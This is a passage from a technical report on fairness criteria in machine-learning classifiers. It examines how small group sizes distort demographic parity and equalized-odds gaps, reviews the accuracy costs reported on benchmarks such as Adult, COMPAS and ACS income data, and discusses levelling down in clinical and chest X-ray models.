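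The larger gaps contain little information because they depend on so few people. A group of one person can only have a selection rate of 0% or 100%. The COMPAS gaps of 0.857, 0.714 and 0.571 are six, five and four sevenths, which suggests that they compare the one Native American defendant with the seven Asian defendants. A different decision for one Asian defendant would change such a gap by about 0.14. The method also uses lotteries, and Narla noticed that identical runs gave different results until the lottery's random seed was fixed. For a group of one, the lottery alone can move the selection rate from 0% to 100%.

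Random forests had a different problem, because Narla followed Fairlearn's documented examples and chose the cutoffs on the same records that had trained the models. A forest that has memorised its training records gives them scores close to 0 or 1, so very different cutoffs select the same people. New people get more scores in between, so the choice of cutoff affects who is selected. On the student data, the parity constraint appeared to widen the forest's gap between boys and girls from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla held out a quarter of the training records from the forest and chose the cutoffs on those, the gap fell to 0.007. On a medical survey, the corresponding figures were 0.253 and 0.037.

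Holding out records leaves fewer for training. For logistic regression and gradient boosting, which memorise less, the held-out cutoffs reduced the gap by less than the original cutoffs did in all four cases that Narla checked. The 0.007 gap is also imprecise. The student data has 395 records, and if Narla tested on a fifth of them, as with COMPAS, the margin of error is around 20 points.

Narla proposes, as a rule of thumb, that the method helps when the original parity gap is large and can do harm when it is small. The constraint narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations that started above 0.2, and each of the five exceptions reverses under one of the two checks. It widened the gap in three of the four that started below 0.05, but one of those three rose only from 0.018 to 0.019, and a gap already close to zero has little room to fall. Five of the 14 combinations use the same law school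 records, which appear in two of the eight evaluations.

The study's most serious limitation concerns accuracy, because the original models used the default cutoff of 50% while the constrained ones used cutoffs that maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate. Without a fairness constraint, balanced accuracy is highest when the cutoff equals the base rate. About 20% of the borrowers in the consumer loan data default, so maximising balanced accuracy means flagging anyone with more than a 20% chance of default instead of 50%. Gradient boosting went from flagging under 4% of borrowers to flagging about 40% in every income group. The parity gap was tiny before and after, so the new objective probably caused almost all of that change.

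The same problem affects the accuracy losses that Narla reports. In one of the law school evaluations, parity seemed to reduce accuracy by 15.9 points for gradient boosting and 14.8 for logistic regression, but by only 1.0 for the random forest, with an almost equal reduction in the gap. Narla takes the forest's result as evidence that fairness need not greatly reduce accuracy. The loss could also be small because the forest memorised its training records, in which case its cutoffs would change little when the objective changed. Separating the two effects would require unconstrained models with the balanced-accuracy cutoff, which Narla acknowledges the study did not include.

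### A rate measured on eight people

Removing groups with fewer than 30 records works reasonably well for demographic parity. It does less for equalized odds, because a group of 40 may have only eight members who are truly positive. If the classifier recognises six of those eight, the true positive rate is 75%. The ordinary formula gives a 95% margin of 30 points, so the interval runs from 45% to an impossible 105%. If the classifier recognised all eight, the same formula would give a margin of zero, even though eight people are too few to determine the rate exactly.

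A better method first treats every true rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. It then weights each rate by the probability that it would produce six successes in eight, and keeps the middle 95% of the total weight. For this cell, the interval is 40% to 93%. If the classifier had recognised all eight, the interval would be 66% to almost 100%.

| Rate in a group of 40 | Count | Measured rate | 95% interval |
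|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 9 of 40 | 22.5% | 12% to 38% |
| True positive rate | 6 of 8 | 75% | 40% to 93% |
| False positive rate | 3 of 32 | 9% | 3% to 24% |

The interval for the true positive rate is twice as wide as the one for the selection rate. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, conclude that the sample size that matters for an odds gap is the number of positive people in the smaller group. This is right when positive outcomes are rare, as in most of their simulated medical data, but when they are common, the number of negative people in that group matters more. Their simulations compare patients by 15 attributes, such as race and income. The rank correlation between the size of an attribute's gap and how often that gap was statistically significant was only 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one that the sample could reliably detect.

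Some auditors now set separate minimum sizes for the two criteria. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares selection rates only for groups with at least 100 test records, and compares error rates only if a group also has at least 30 positives and 30 negatives. Even at these minimums, the margins of error are wide. One of its comparisons of true positive rates uses 43 hospital visits from 38 patients in one group and 31 visits from 24 patients in the other. Repeat visits by the same patient add less information than visits by different patients, so the margins are wider than the visit counts alone would give.

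The same audit shows why it helps to report an interval. It reran the models with different numerical settings, such as lower precision, and checked each again against a 5-point limit on the gap. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the interval included 5 points, and in none of the 43 where it didn't.

### The largest gap among many groups

The parity gap and the odds gap both compare the highest and lowest rates, so they grow with the number of groups even if the classifier treats every group identically. By chance, some group will have an unusually high measured rate and another an unusually low one, and the maximum picks out exactly those two. The errors can't cancel, because a gap is never negative. The table shows the average measured gap, in percentage points, when every group has a true positive rate of exactly 80%:

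| Number of groups | 50 positives in each | 500 positives in each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 6 |
| 20 | 21 | 7 |

If an employer moved from comparing two groups to comparing ten, with 50 positives in each, the average gap would almost triple even though the classifier had not changed. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proves that several common measures of difference between groups have this upward bias. Gaps calculated with different numbers of groups therefore cannot be fairly compared, according to slides from a later workshop, *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023).

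The slides also give a correction for one measure, the variance of the rates across groups. The correction subtracts the average squared standard error of the groups' rates, which is roughly the variance that sampling error alone would produce, and sets any negative result to zero. The maximum has no such simple correction, so an auditor who wants to know whether groups really differ would do better to use the variance or test each group separately.

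If an auditor runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes a procedure that limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the groups it flags. This guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds as samples become large, so it offers the least reassurance for the smallest groups.

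### How small is too small?

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, designed a test that compares a group's selection rate with everyone else's, using a method that depends on the group's size. If the group and everyone else each include at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people, it uses a standard test based on the normal curve. Otherwise, it calculates an interval for the difference by the method used above for the cell of eight, starting with every rate equally plausible. In either case, the difference counts as a violation only if the 95% interval excludes zero.

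They tried the size-adaptive test on 20 random splits each of COMPAS and Adult, the census income data, and compared it with a fixed limit of 10 points on the gap. For one small group in COMPAS, the gap exceeded the fixed limit in about half of the splits, depending on who happened to be in the test set. The size-adaptive test gave the same result in every split. For one large group in Adult, the gap was below 10 points but clearly not zero, so only the size-adaptive test reported it. Statistical significance doesn't show whether a gap that small matters.

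For some groups, no result could ever be significant. If a classifier rejects half of the population, a group of ten must have at least nine rejections before the test finds that it is at a disadvantage. If the classifier rejects 90% of the population, the group must have at least 35 members, all rejected. The limit follows from the starting assumption. When a share r of everyone else is rejected and all n members of a group are too, the interval excludes r only if

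r^(n+1) < 0.025.

With r = 0.9, the smallest n that satisfies this is 35.

The same reasoning applies to true positive rates, with n as the number of positives. Suppose the rate is 80% in the rest of the population. In a cell with eight positives, the classifier would have to miss at least four of them before the test could show a disadvantage. The test could never show that the group was favoured, because even eight successes in eight give an interval that starts at 66%, below the 80% rate.

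An audit can miss a real gap in true positive rates when a group has few positives. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulates a large reference group with a true positive rate of 85% and a small group with a rate of 70%. A test detected this 15-point gap in about 9% of small groups with 5 positives, 52% of those with 30 and 95% of those with 120. The test also flagged about 7% of groups with no gap, so with 5 positives it barely distinguishes a real gap from none.

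These results fit a standard approximation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between a small group and a much larger one, the number of people needed in the small group is about

8 × r(1 − r) / gap²,

where r is the small group's true rate. For a gap of 15 points and a true positive rate of 70%, this is about 75 positives. If the group's base rate is 20%, as in the employer's group B, that means about 375 members. Detecting an equally large gap in selection rates would take only about 65 members if the group's selection rate is 24%. An audit of equalized odds therefore needs almost six times as many people in this case.

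*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also applies the idea during training. Its method penalises a gap in true positive rates mainly when the gap is larger than chance could easily produce. In simulated groups with about six positives, an ordinary penalty on every gap reduced the average gap by 9.0 points on the training records but only 3.7 on new ones, so most of the apparent improvement came from fitting noise. The size-aware penalty reduced it by 9.8 points on the training records and 7.1 on new ones. On German credit records, where hardly any gap could be distinguished from chance, predictions made with the size-aware penalty were about as good as those made with no penalty. When the researchers removed the test for chance but kept the same penalty setting, the model became about as uninformative as one that gives everyone a 50% chance.

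The same researchers compared true positive rates in COMPAS across 35 groups defined by race, sex, age and their combinations, using half of the 4,966 records as the test set. An average of 27 groups still differed significantly from everyone else after a correction for multiple tests. On the German credit data, with 500 test records and about 31 groups, the average was 0.3. The gaps in COMPAS are therefore mostly real, although seven or eight people can make them look much larger than they are.

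A test that finds no gap in a small group doesn't show that the group is treated fairly, and a training method that ignores uncertain gaps will leave some real gaps in place. The paper recommends calling such a group unresolved and publishing its size, its interval and the smallest gap the audit could have found. An auditor can then collect more records or combine similar groups. If neither is possible, the auditor can examine the features and rules behind the decisions, which doesn't require a large sample.

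## Census income and other benchmarks: the measured cost of switching

Switching a model from demographic parity to equalized odds usually makes little difference to overall accuracy on public benchmark data sets. In the four direct comparisons below, accuracy fell by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points on two data sets and rose by 0.4 and 2.3 points on the other two. The comparisons don't include accuracy figures for the smallest cells, where the switch could matter most.

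### The income data

The most common test is to predict whether a person in the Adult data set earns more than $50,000 a year. The data set's 48,842 records come from a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 300 fairness papers had used the data set.

Women make up a third of the records. About 11% of them earn more than $50,000, compared with 30% of men. The data therefore include only about 1,770 high-earning women, compared with about 9,900 high-earning men, 14,400 lower-earning women and 22,700 lower-earning men.

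The imbalance is so large because $50,000 was a high income in 1994, when the median was $26,000. It was at the 76th percentile for everyone, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A rule that predicts a low income for every woman is therefore right 89% of the time. Ding and colleagues' logistic regression was right about 92.7% of women and 91.4% of Black people, compared with 85% of people overall. They call this untypical because models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. The high accuracy for women is also not evidence that the model recognises the few who earn more than $50,000.

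To see how much the income threshold matters, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data from the original survey with exact incomes. They varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000 and applied three fairness methods to gradient-boosted trees at each step. Both parity and equal opportunity lowered accuracy much more when the threshold was near $25,000 than near $50,000. This is probably partly because rejecting everyone satisfies both criteria. At $50,000, rejecting everyone is right 76% of the time, so neither criterion can lower the accuracy of a model that is right 85% of the time by more than 9 points. At the median income, rejecting everyone is right only half the time, so accuracy can fall further.

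With demographic parity enforced during training, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the income cutoff rose. At the highest cutoffs, so few people counted as high earners that the margins of error for true positive rates were too wide to compare methods meaningfully.

Ding and colleagues proposed replacing Adult with data from the American Community Survey (ACS), which goes to about 3.5 million US households a year. Their income task for 2018, ACSIncome, has 1,664,500 records. It keeps Adult's $50,000 threshold, but 37% of the people are now above it. Gradient boosting is 79.7% accurate and rejecting everyone is 63.1% accurate, so a fairness criterion can reduce accuracy by more than on Adult. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) gives the makeup of the Californian records: half are women, and 62% of the people are white, 17% Asian and 5%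 Black.

More records reduce sampling error but not real differences between groups. Ding and colleagues found that larger data sets did not necessarily have smaller gaps. They also found that the same fairness method had very different effects in different states, so a national figure can be badly wrong for any one state.

### Both criteria on the same models

Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, applied each criterion to the same trained neural networks. They froze everything except the last layer, gave that layer a separate constant for each group, and retrained it to maximise accuracy minus λ times the gap. A larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap. They trained on 80% of each data set, tested on the other 20% and averaged three runs. Two of their data sets are new to this report or are used for a new task. In CelebA, the network predicts whether annotators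 labelled a face attractive. In Drug, it predicts whether a person used methamphetamine in the past year, used it earlier or never used it.

Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, fixed the number of people selected, as a university with a set number of places must. They replaced the most accurate selection with one that satisfied demographic parity or equal opportunity, and measured the accuracy lost at every selection rate from 1% to 100%. They used gradient-boosted trees for tabular data and standard image networks for photographs.

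In the table, percentages are accuracies, and figures in points are average losses over all those selection rates. A blank means the study doesn't give the figure. Cell sizes are for the whole data set, and several are calculated from the published shares of each group and outcome.

| Study and data | Smallest group or cell | No criterion | Parity | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity | Gap left: parity, odds (points) |
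|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues, Adult | 1,770 high-earning women | 85.2% | 83.6% | 83.5% | | 3.0, 3.1 |
| Chai and colleagues, COMPAS | 966 white reoffenders | 65.6% | 64.2% | 63.9% | | 1.3, 1.0 |
| Chai and colleagues, CelebA (attractive) | About 80,000 men | 82.7% | 81.2% | 81.5% | | 2.9, 3.0 |
| Chai and colleagues, Drug | | 70.6% | 66.5% | 68.8% | | 5.7, 5.0 |
| Goethals and colleagues, Adult | 1,770 high-earning women | | −1.1 points | | −0.5 points | |
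| Goethals and colleagues, COMPAS | 700 white defendants not rated low-risk | | −1.7 points | | −0.8 points | |
| Goethals and colleagues, Dutch census | 9,900 women in prestigious jobs | | −2.6 points | | −0.8 points | |
| Goethals and colleagues, law school | 920 non-white students who failed | | −0.7 points | | −0.4 points | |
| Goethals and colleagues, CelebA (earrings) | 1,840 men with earrings | | −2.6 points | | −0.5 points | |
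| Goethals and colleagues, Fitzpatrick17K (skin cancer) | 5,090 images of black skin | | 0.0 points | | 0.0 points | |

On Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, Chai and colleagues' networks lost 1.1 to 1.7 points of accuracy under either equalized odds or demographic parity, and the losses under the two criteria differed by at most 0.4 points. Accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.8 points, so differences this small could be chance. Chai and colleagues also tested an older method that only changes each group's cutoff. When the remaining fairness gaps were nearly equal, its accuracy was 0.1 to 0.5 points lower under equalized odds than under parity.

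The drug use dataset is the exception, with accuracy 2.3 points higher under equalized odds than under demographic parity. The unconstrained network had a parity gap of 26 points and an odds gap of 23, so enforcing parity required a slightly larger correction. The test set has only about 377 people, so the 2.3-point difference amounts to about nine of them.

The two gaps in the last column are calculated differently. For tasks with two outcomes, Chai and colleagues add the difference in true positive rates to the difference in false positive rates, so a sum of 3.1 points on Adult means that the larger difference is between about 1.6 and 3.1 points. The networks trained for equalized odds therefore met a slightly stricter limit than those trained for parity.

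The Adult figures may also contain an error. Chai and colleagues list 65,123 records, which is exactly the 48,842 in the data set plus the 16,281 in its standard test file. If those 16,281 people appear twice, a random split puts some of them in both the training and the test data, which could make all the accuracies too high. The comparison between the criteria should be less affected, since the same error applies to both.

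Goethals and colleagues' second criterion is equal opportunity, not full equalized odds. It lowered accuracy by 0 to 0.8 points, compared with 0 to 2.6 for parity. The loss was smaller than parity's on every data set except Fitzpatrick17K, where both losses round to zero. Equal opportunity was also cheaper than parity for the lender with credit scores. Full equalized odds adds a constraint, so it lowers accuracy at least as much as equal opportunity does. A developer who switched from parity to full equalized odds would therefore gain less accuracy than these figures suggest, and might lose some.

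Their averages also include selection rates that few organisations would choose, such as 1% or 99%, where no criterion can change many decisions. Losses are largest near the share of people that an unconstrained model would select, so a typical user would lose more than the average in the table. The size of the loss also depends on the measure. On CelebA, parity lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and precision, the share of selected people who are truly positive, by 6.9. Equal opportunity lowered them by 0.5 and 0.9 points.

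The two COMPAS rows describe different tasks. Chai and colleagues predict reoffending, but Goethals and colleagues seem to predict the COMPAS rating itself. Their positive outcome is "low risk", and it is 24.6 points more common among white defendants, which nearly matches the racial difference ProPublica found in COMPAS scores.

### Ceilings on accuracy

Chai and colleagues also calculated the best accuracy that any method could reach with a given network. They describe a classifier by its confusion vector, which for two groups is a list of four numbers: the true positive rate and the true negative rate (one minus the false positive rate) in each group. Accuracy is a weighted sum of the four, and each weight is the size of a cell. For the employer's 1,000 applicants,

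accuracy = 0.40 × TPR in A + 0.40 × TNR in A + 0.04 × TPR in B + 0.16 × TNR in B.

The parity gap and the odds gap are equally simple to write in terms of the four numbers, so a computer can find the most accurate confusion vector for any permitted gap almost instantly. Chai and colleagues keep the answer realistic by capping each group's accuracy at what an unconstrained network achieves for that group, whether trained on everyone or on that group alone.

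This ceiling stays almost flat under equalized odds as the permitted gap shrinks, but falls noticeably under demographic parity. They conclude that equalized odds doesn't inherently reduce accuracy.

That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation limits each group's accuracy without using its ROC curve. In the employer example, the classifier had a true positive rate of 90% in group A and 80% in group B, with a false positive rate of 10% in both, so it was right about 90% of group A and 88% of group B. A true positive rate of 93.3% and a false positive rate of 13.3% in both groups would give the same two accuracies with no odds gap, so the ceiling implies no loss. But the employer may have no way to find 93% of the qualified people in group B while accepting only 13% of the unqualified ones. When base rates differ, such a pair of rates often exists mathematically, because there are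 two rates to choose and two accuracies to match.

These limits are loose for parity as well. They force a loss of accuracy only if the base rates differ by more than the sum of the two groups' error rates. On Adult, the base rates of men and women differ by about 19 points, while Ding and colleagues' logistic regression misclassified 7% of women and, by implication, 19% of men, a total of 26 points. A ceiling built only from these limits should therefore be flat on Adult under parity too, and it is unclear why the published one would fall. The accuracies of the trained networks are better evidence, and they are about equal under the two criteria.

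Chai and colleagues give another estimate of the accuracy lost under exact equalized odds, assuming that scores in every cell follow normal curves of the same width. They put the loss at 1.3 points on COMPAS, 2.9 on CelebA and 4.4 on Adult. The trained networks, which stopped a few points short of equality, lost only 1.1 on CelebA and 1.7 on Adult. If the estimates are right, closing the last few points of the gap on these two datasets loses more accuracy than closing all the rest. The estimates are rough, though, since the network lost more than predicted on COMPAS.

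In *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*, Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues (2024) looked for the best attainable accuracy by dividing the people in a data set into 256 types with similar features and estimating how many people of each type belonged to each group and had each outcome. They then calculated what share of each type to accept to maximise accuracy within the permitted gap. On Adult, the law school records and the Dutch census, most fairness criteria could be met exactly with little loss of accuracy when imposed one at a time.

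The real data sets are too small for 256 types. By Lazri and colleagues' standard of precision, Adult supports 48 types and the law school data set supports only 20. The researchers therefore trained a generator on the real records and drew a million artificial people from it. The artificial people make the calculation smoother but add no information about a rare cell beyond what the original records contain.

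Combining parity with a second criterion was easier on Adult and the law school records than on the Dutch census. This may be partly because giving everyone the same decision satisfies both parity and equalized odds. The best such decision is right 76% of the time on Adult and 89% on the law school records, but only 52% on the Dutch census.

### Unequal models and unequal tolerances

Researchers often compare fairness methods that start from different models. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) found that the accuracies reported for Adult in a few earlier papers differed by up to 17 points. That is about ten times the accuracy Chai and colleagues lost by imposing either criterion on the same data. Differences in how researchers cleaned and split the records can therefore affect accuracy far more than a criterion does.

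FFB is a benchmark that runs many fairness methods under the same conditions, with 45,079 training runs on 14 data sets. Its published plots of accuracy against fairness show that narrowing the demographic parity gap usually lowers accuracy, and that HSIC, one of the methods in Laakom and colleagues' overfitting tests, gives the best overall balance between accuracy and parity. The plots don't cover equalized odds, so they can't be used to measure how switching between it and demographic parity affects accuracy.

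*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) introduced a way to compare methods on equal terms. Suppose a new method produces a model that is 80% accurate with an odds gap of 5 points, while post-processing an older model gives 79% accuracy with no gap. The new method's extra point might come from a better way of satisfying the criterion, from better initial scores, or from the 5-point gap it was allowed.

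Their procedure, called unprocessing, separates these explanations. To see how good the new model's scores are, they ignore the criterion and choose the cutoff in each group that gives the highest accuracy. They then take the most accurate scores available and choose cutoffs again, allowing the same 5-point gap as the new method. A program does this by picking a point for each group in its reachable region of the ROC plot, keeping the points within 5 percentage points of each other on both axes. In one of their examples, a tolerance of 5 points made the lottery unnecessary.

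Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of five ACS tasks, using 20 combinations of fairness method and learning algorithm and four racial groups. Further tests on two groups and on a medical survey brought the total to 11,000. In every test, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat the accuracy of all the others at every permitted odds gap, within the 95% margin of error. On some tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, which suggests that the method helped by improving the scores. Cruz and Hardt tested only equalized odds, so their results don't show how much accuracy would be lost by switching from parity.

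Their conclusion seems to conflict with Chai and colleagues' results on Adult, where retraining the last layer was 1.3 points more accurate than moving the cutoffs and left a similar gap. The cutoff method's accuracy varied by about as much across the three runs, so the difference may be due to chance. Retraining can also improve the scores themselves. Unprocessing the retrained network would show whether it did, but Chai and colleagues don't report that test.

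The gap on new people can also differ from the tolerance a developer sets. In Chai and colleagues' tests, the original post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues aimed for no odds gap at all. On new people, it left gaps of 10 to 12 points, measured as the sum of the two differences, and lowered accuracy by about 3 points. A comparison that assumed the method achieved exact equality would have misjudged both its fairness and its relative accuracy loss. Narla's accuracy losses have another flaw, because the constrained models in that study also had a different objective from the unconstrained ones.

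The odds gap also depends on the number of groups. On ACSIncome, the most accurate model had an odds gap of 38 points across Cruz and Hardt's four racial groups but 16 points when they kept only white and Black people. Sampling error probably explains little of this difference, because the dataset has 1.6 million records. The accuracy loss measured on the two largest groups may therefore be far lower than the loss for a model that has to equalize odds across all four.

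Goethals and colleagues use "EO" for equal opportunity, but in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) and *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025), it means equalized odds. Combining results labeled "EO" from these papers would therefore compare a criterion on two cells with a criterion on four.

Neither of those two studies measures how much accuracy is lost by switching from one criterion to the other. The first reports both gaps for each of its models and finds that its method loses about 1% of accuracy on Adult compared with the most accurate alternatives. The second tries to satisfy parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and other criteria at once, on COMPAS and ACSIncome. To measure the loss from switching, researchers have to enforce each criterion separately on the same starting model.

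### The part played by cell size

None of these studies isolates cell size as a cause of lost accuracy. Goethals and colleagues come closest, in an experiment that changed one property of the Adult dataset at a time. Narrowing the difference in base rates reduced the accuracy lost under both criteria, especially parity. When they added random noise to the women's features, both losses grew, with the larger increase under equal opportunity. These results fit the earlier rough rule about base rates and predictability.

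They also removed women at random, and the average cost of both criteria fell as the group shrank. The reason is that fewer decisions had to change. If a group has 20 members among 1,000 people, an organisation with a fixed number of places can satisfy parity or equal opportunity with at most about 20 swaps. Each swap adds at most two errors, so accuracy can't fall by more than about 4 points. (Goethals and colleagues give half this limit, apparently counting one error per swap.)

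The accuracy loss from full equalized odds has no such limit. It reached 34 points for the employer when the data were useless for a group of 20, and an experiment on equal opportunity can't measure that kind of loss.

Removing women at random also shrinks their high-earner and low-earner cells in the same proportion, so it doesn't test what happens when only the high-earner cell is small. And because overall accuracy averages over everyone, it can change little even when the women who remain are classified much less accurately. High-earning women are 3.6% of the Adult records, so if a criterion lowered their true positive rate by 28 points, overall accuracy would fall by only 1 point, which is less than the typical loss in the first rows of the table.

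Gap estimates are noisier when they rely on small cells. Han and colleagues trained ordinary networks ten times on different splits of each data set. On Adult, the parity gap between men and women averaged 16.7 points with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the gap in true positive rates averaged 7.9 points with a standard deviation of 2.9. If they tested on a fifth of the records, each test set had about 320 high-earning women, and sampling error alone would produce standard deviations of about 0.7 and 3 points, respectively.

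Their ACS income data have 195,665 records, with nearly equal numbers of men and women and 41% high earners. The standard deviations on these data were 0.3 for the parity gap and 0.4 for the gap in true positive rates. The gap in true positive rates was therefore about four times as noisy as the parity gap on Adult, but only slightly noisier on the ACS data. On the German credit records, which cover 1,000 people, the odds gap between men and women averaged 14.5 points with a standard deviation of 11.6, so a single split could make almost any method look good or bad.

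The ACS data are large enough for the missing experiment, which would measure how much of the accuracy loss comes from having few high earners in one group. A researcher could remove high earners in that group from the training data a few at a time and reweight the rest so that the group's base rate stayed the same. The researcher would then apply equalized odds and demographic parity with the same tolerance and measure accuracy for each combination of group and income level on a large separate test set.

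## Clinical risk models: accuracy inside each group

Several studies of medical prediction report how well a model works for each group of patients, which can reveal losses that overall accuracy hides. In two of the largest studies, pushing a model towards equalized odds usually made it worse for every group, including the group it already served worst.

### Twenty-five hospital experiments

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained neural networks on three sets of hospital records:

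| Database | Patients | Outcomes predicted | Groups compared by |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARR (Stanford hospitals) | 198,644 | Death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, readmission within 30 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |
| Optum (US insurance claims) | 8,074,571 | A stay of a week or more, readmission within 30 days | Sex, age |
| MIMIC-III (intensive care in Boston) | 26,170 | Death in intensive care, death in hospital, more than three or seven days in intensive care | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |

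Pairing each outcome with each attribute gives 25 experiments. The networks gave every patient a risk score between 0 and 1, and training added a penalty for differences between groups. Under demographic parity, the penalty grew with the distance between each group's distribution of scores and the distribution among all patients. Under equalized odds, it depended on the same distance, measured separately for patients who had the outcome and patients who didn't. Both versions are stricter than the usual criteria, because matching the whole distribution equalizes the rates at every cutoff.

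Pfohl and colleagues tried ten penalty strengths and measured each group's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and calibration. AUROC is the probability that a patient who had the outcome gets a higher score than one who didn't. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 10% of the patients with a 10% risk score have the outcome.

As the equalized odds penalty became stronger, the AUROC fell steadily in every group, with few exceptions, and calibration generally got worse. The parity penalty did about as much damage in some experiments, changed little in others, and helped in a few. When the network predicted readmission at Stanford, a parity penalty raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69.

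Part of this contrast follows from the criteria. A developer can give two groups the same distribution of scores by stretching or squeezing each group's scores without changing the order of patients within the group, so parity need not lower any group's AUROC, though it can worsen calibration if the groups' base rates differ. Equalized odds at every cutoff requires identical ROC curves. Without a penalty, the AUROC for readmission ranged from 0.66 for Black patients to 0.80 for the group labelled "Other", so AUROC had to fall for the better-served groups unless the network could improve its ranking of Black patients.

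The training method may be partly responsible for the loss of accuracy in even the worst-served groups, which the criterion doesn't explain. Pfohl and colleagues chose the networks' settings without a penalty and then kept them fixed, and they acknowledge that training with constraints might do less harm than penalties. In one experiment, a strong penalty for equal opportunity between men and women widened the gap it was meant to close. In another, the same kind of penalty nearly eliminated the differences in scores between age groups but greatly reduced the AUROC in all of them.

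Some groups had very few patients with the outcome being predicted, even in databases this large. Stanford's records include 7,813 Black patients, of whom about 450 were readmitted. Pfohl and colleagues tested on a tenth of the records, which would include about 45 of those readmissions. With so few, an AUROC of 0.66 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.09. They averaged ten networks, but tested all ten on the same patients, so the spread among the networks doesn't include this error. The increase to 0.69 was measured on the same patients, so it is more precise than either figure alone, but it could still be due to chance. In MIMIC-III, the test set would contain only about three deaths in intensive care among patients under 30.

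### Levelling down in a cancer screening program

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) illustrate levelling down with a lung cancer prediction model that misses more future cases among Black patients than white patients.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital screens 10,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, and 5% of each group will develop cancer. The model flags 90% of the future cancers in group A and 70% in group B, with a false positive rate of 10% in both.

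| Policy | Missed cancers, A | Missed cancers, B | False alarms, A | False alarms, B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 15 | 950 | 95 | 89.9% |
| Lower B's cutoff | 50 | 10 | 950 | 190 | 89.1% |
| Then lower B's cutoff again, to equal opportunity | 50 | 5 | 950 | 380 | 87.4% |
| Or raise A's cutoff, to equal opportunity | 100 | 10 | 475 | 190 | 93.0% |
| Or give A the same two rates as B (equalized odds) | 100 | 10 | 1,900 | 190 | 80.0% |

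Lowering group B's cutoff finds five more cancers and causes 95 more false alarms, which the hospital may well accept. Group A's true positive rate is still 10 points higher. Lowering B's cutoff again would close the gap by finding another five cancers, but would also cause 190 more false alarms.

Raising A's cutoff also closes the gap, but the hospital then misses 50 more cancers in group A and finds no more in group B. This levelling down has the highest accuracy in the table because a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan each count as one error. By the same measure, flagging nobody would be 95% accurate. A program that maximises accuracy subject to equal opportunity would therefore raise A's cutoff rather than help group B. Healthy people in group A avoid 475 scans, but when the hospital set the original cutoff, it decided that finding the extra cancers justified those scans.

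The last row also equalizes false positive rates. Group A gets 50 more missed cancers and 950 more false alarms than in the second row, with no change for group B. Demographic parity would require almost no change here, since the original model flags 14% of group A and 13% of group B.

Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that fairness software tends to level down because changing the decisions the model is least sure about reduces accuracy least, and every group has some of those decisions. They ran the introductory example from Fairlearn on the Adult income data, with deeper decision trees than the original. Whether they equalized selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates, the program improved that rate for one group and worsened it for the other. They admit that this alone doesn't prove levelling down, since the second group's loss may have been necessary for the first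 group's gain. Reporting only the size of the gap can't show whether levelling down occurred, because it doesn't show which group's rate changed.

### Chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CheXclusion*, found that networks trained on public collections of chest X-rays had unequal true positive rates by sex, age, race and type of insurance. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, tested whether existing methods could reduce such gaps. They used 376,206 images from Boston and 222,792 from Stanford, and trained separate networks to recognise fractures, collapsed lungs and images with no sign of disease.

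Their detailed results are for the last task on the Boston images. Three methods penalised differences between ethnic groups in the scores of patients with the same true outcome. With a strong enough penalty, all three achieved equalized odds, but the AUROC then fell sharply in every group. No penalty strength improved any group's AUROC or calibration, and a group's true positive rate rose only if its false positive rate also rose.

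None of the methods designed to help the worst-served group, including a version of worst-cell training that used whole groups instead of cells, did better than showing the network equal numbers of images from each group. Training a separate network for each group was sometimes worse.

These results are stronger evidence against the training methods than against equalized odds. At a single cutoff, the ordinary network labeled Black patients' images healthy more often than white patients', both when the images were healthy and when they weren't. Its AUROC and calibration did not differ significantly between the two groups. One would expect this pattern when base rates differ, and 44% of the images of Black patients had no finding, compared with 35% for white patients. Separate cutoffs might have closed much of the gap without harming the ranking, but Zhang and colleagues left such post-processing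 for later work. They note that moving cutoffs has a drawback in medicine, where guidelines often tie a treatment to a particular level of risk.

Memorisation may also have misled researchers in this field. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) reviewed published methods for equalizing error rates in image recognition and found that none used held-out images to estimate those rates. On training images, a large network has almost no gap between groups to correct, as in the MinDiff experiments. Most of the methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group.

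### The dispute over equal error rates

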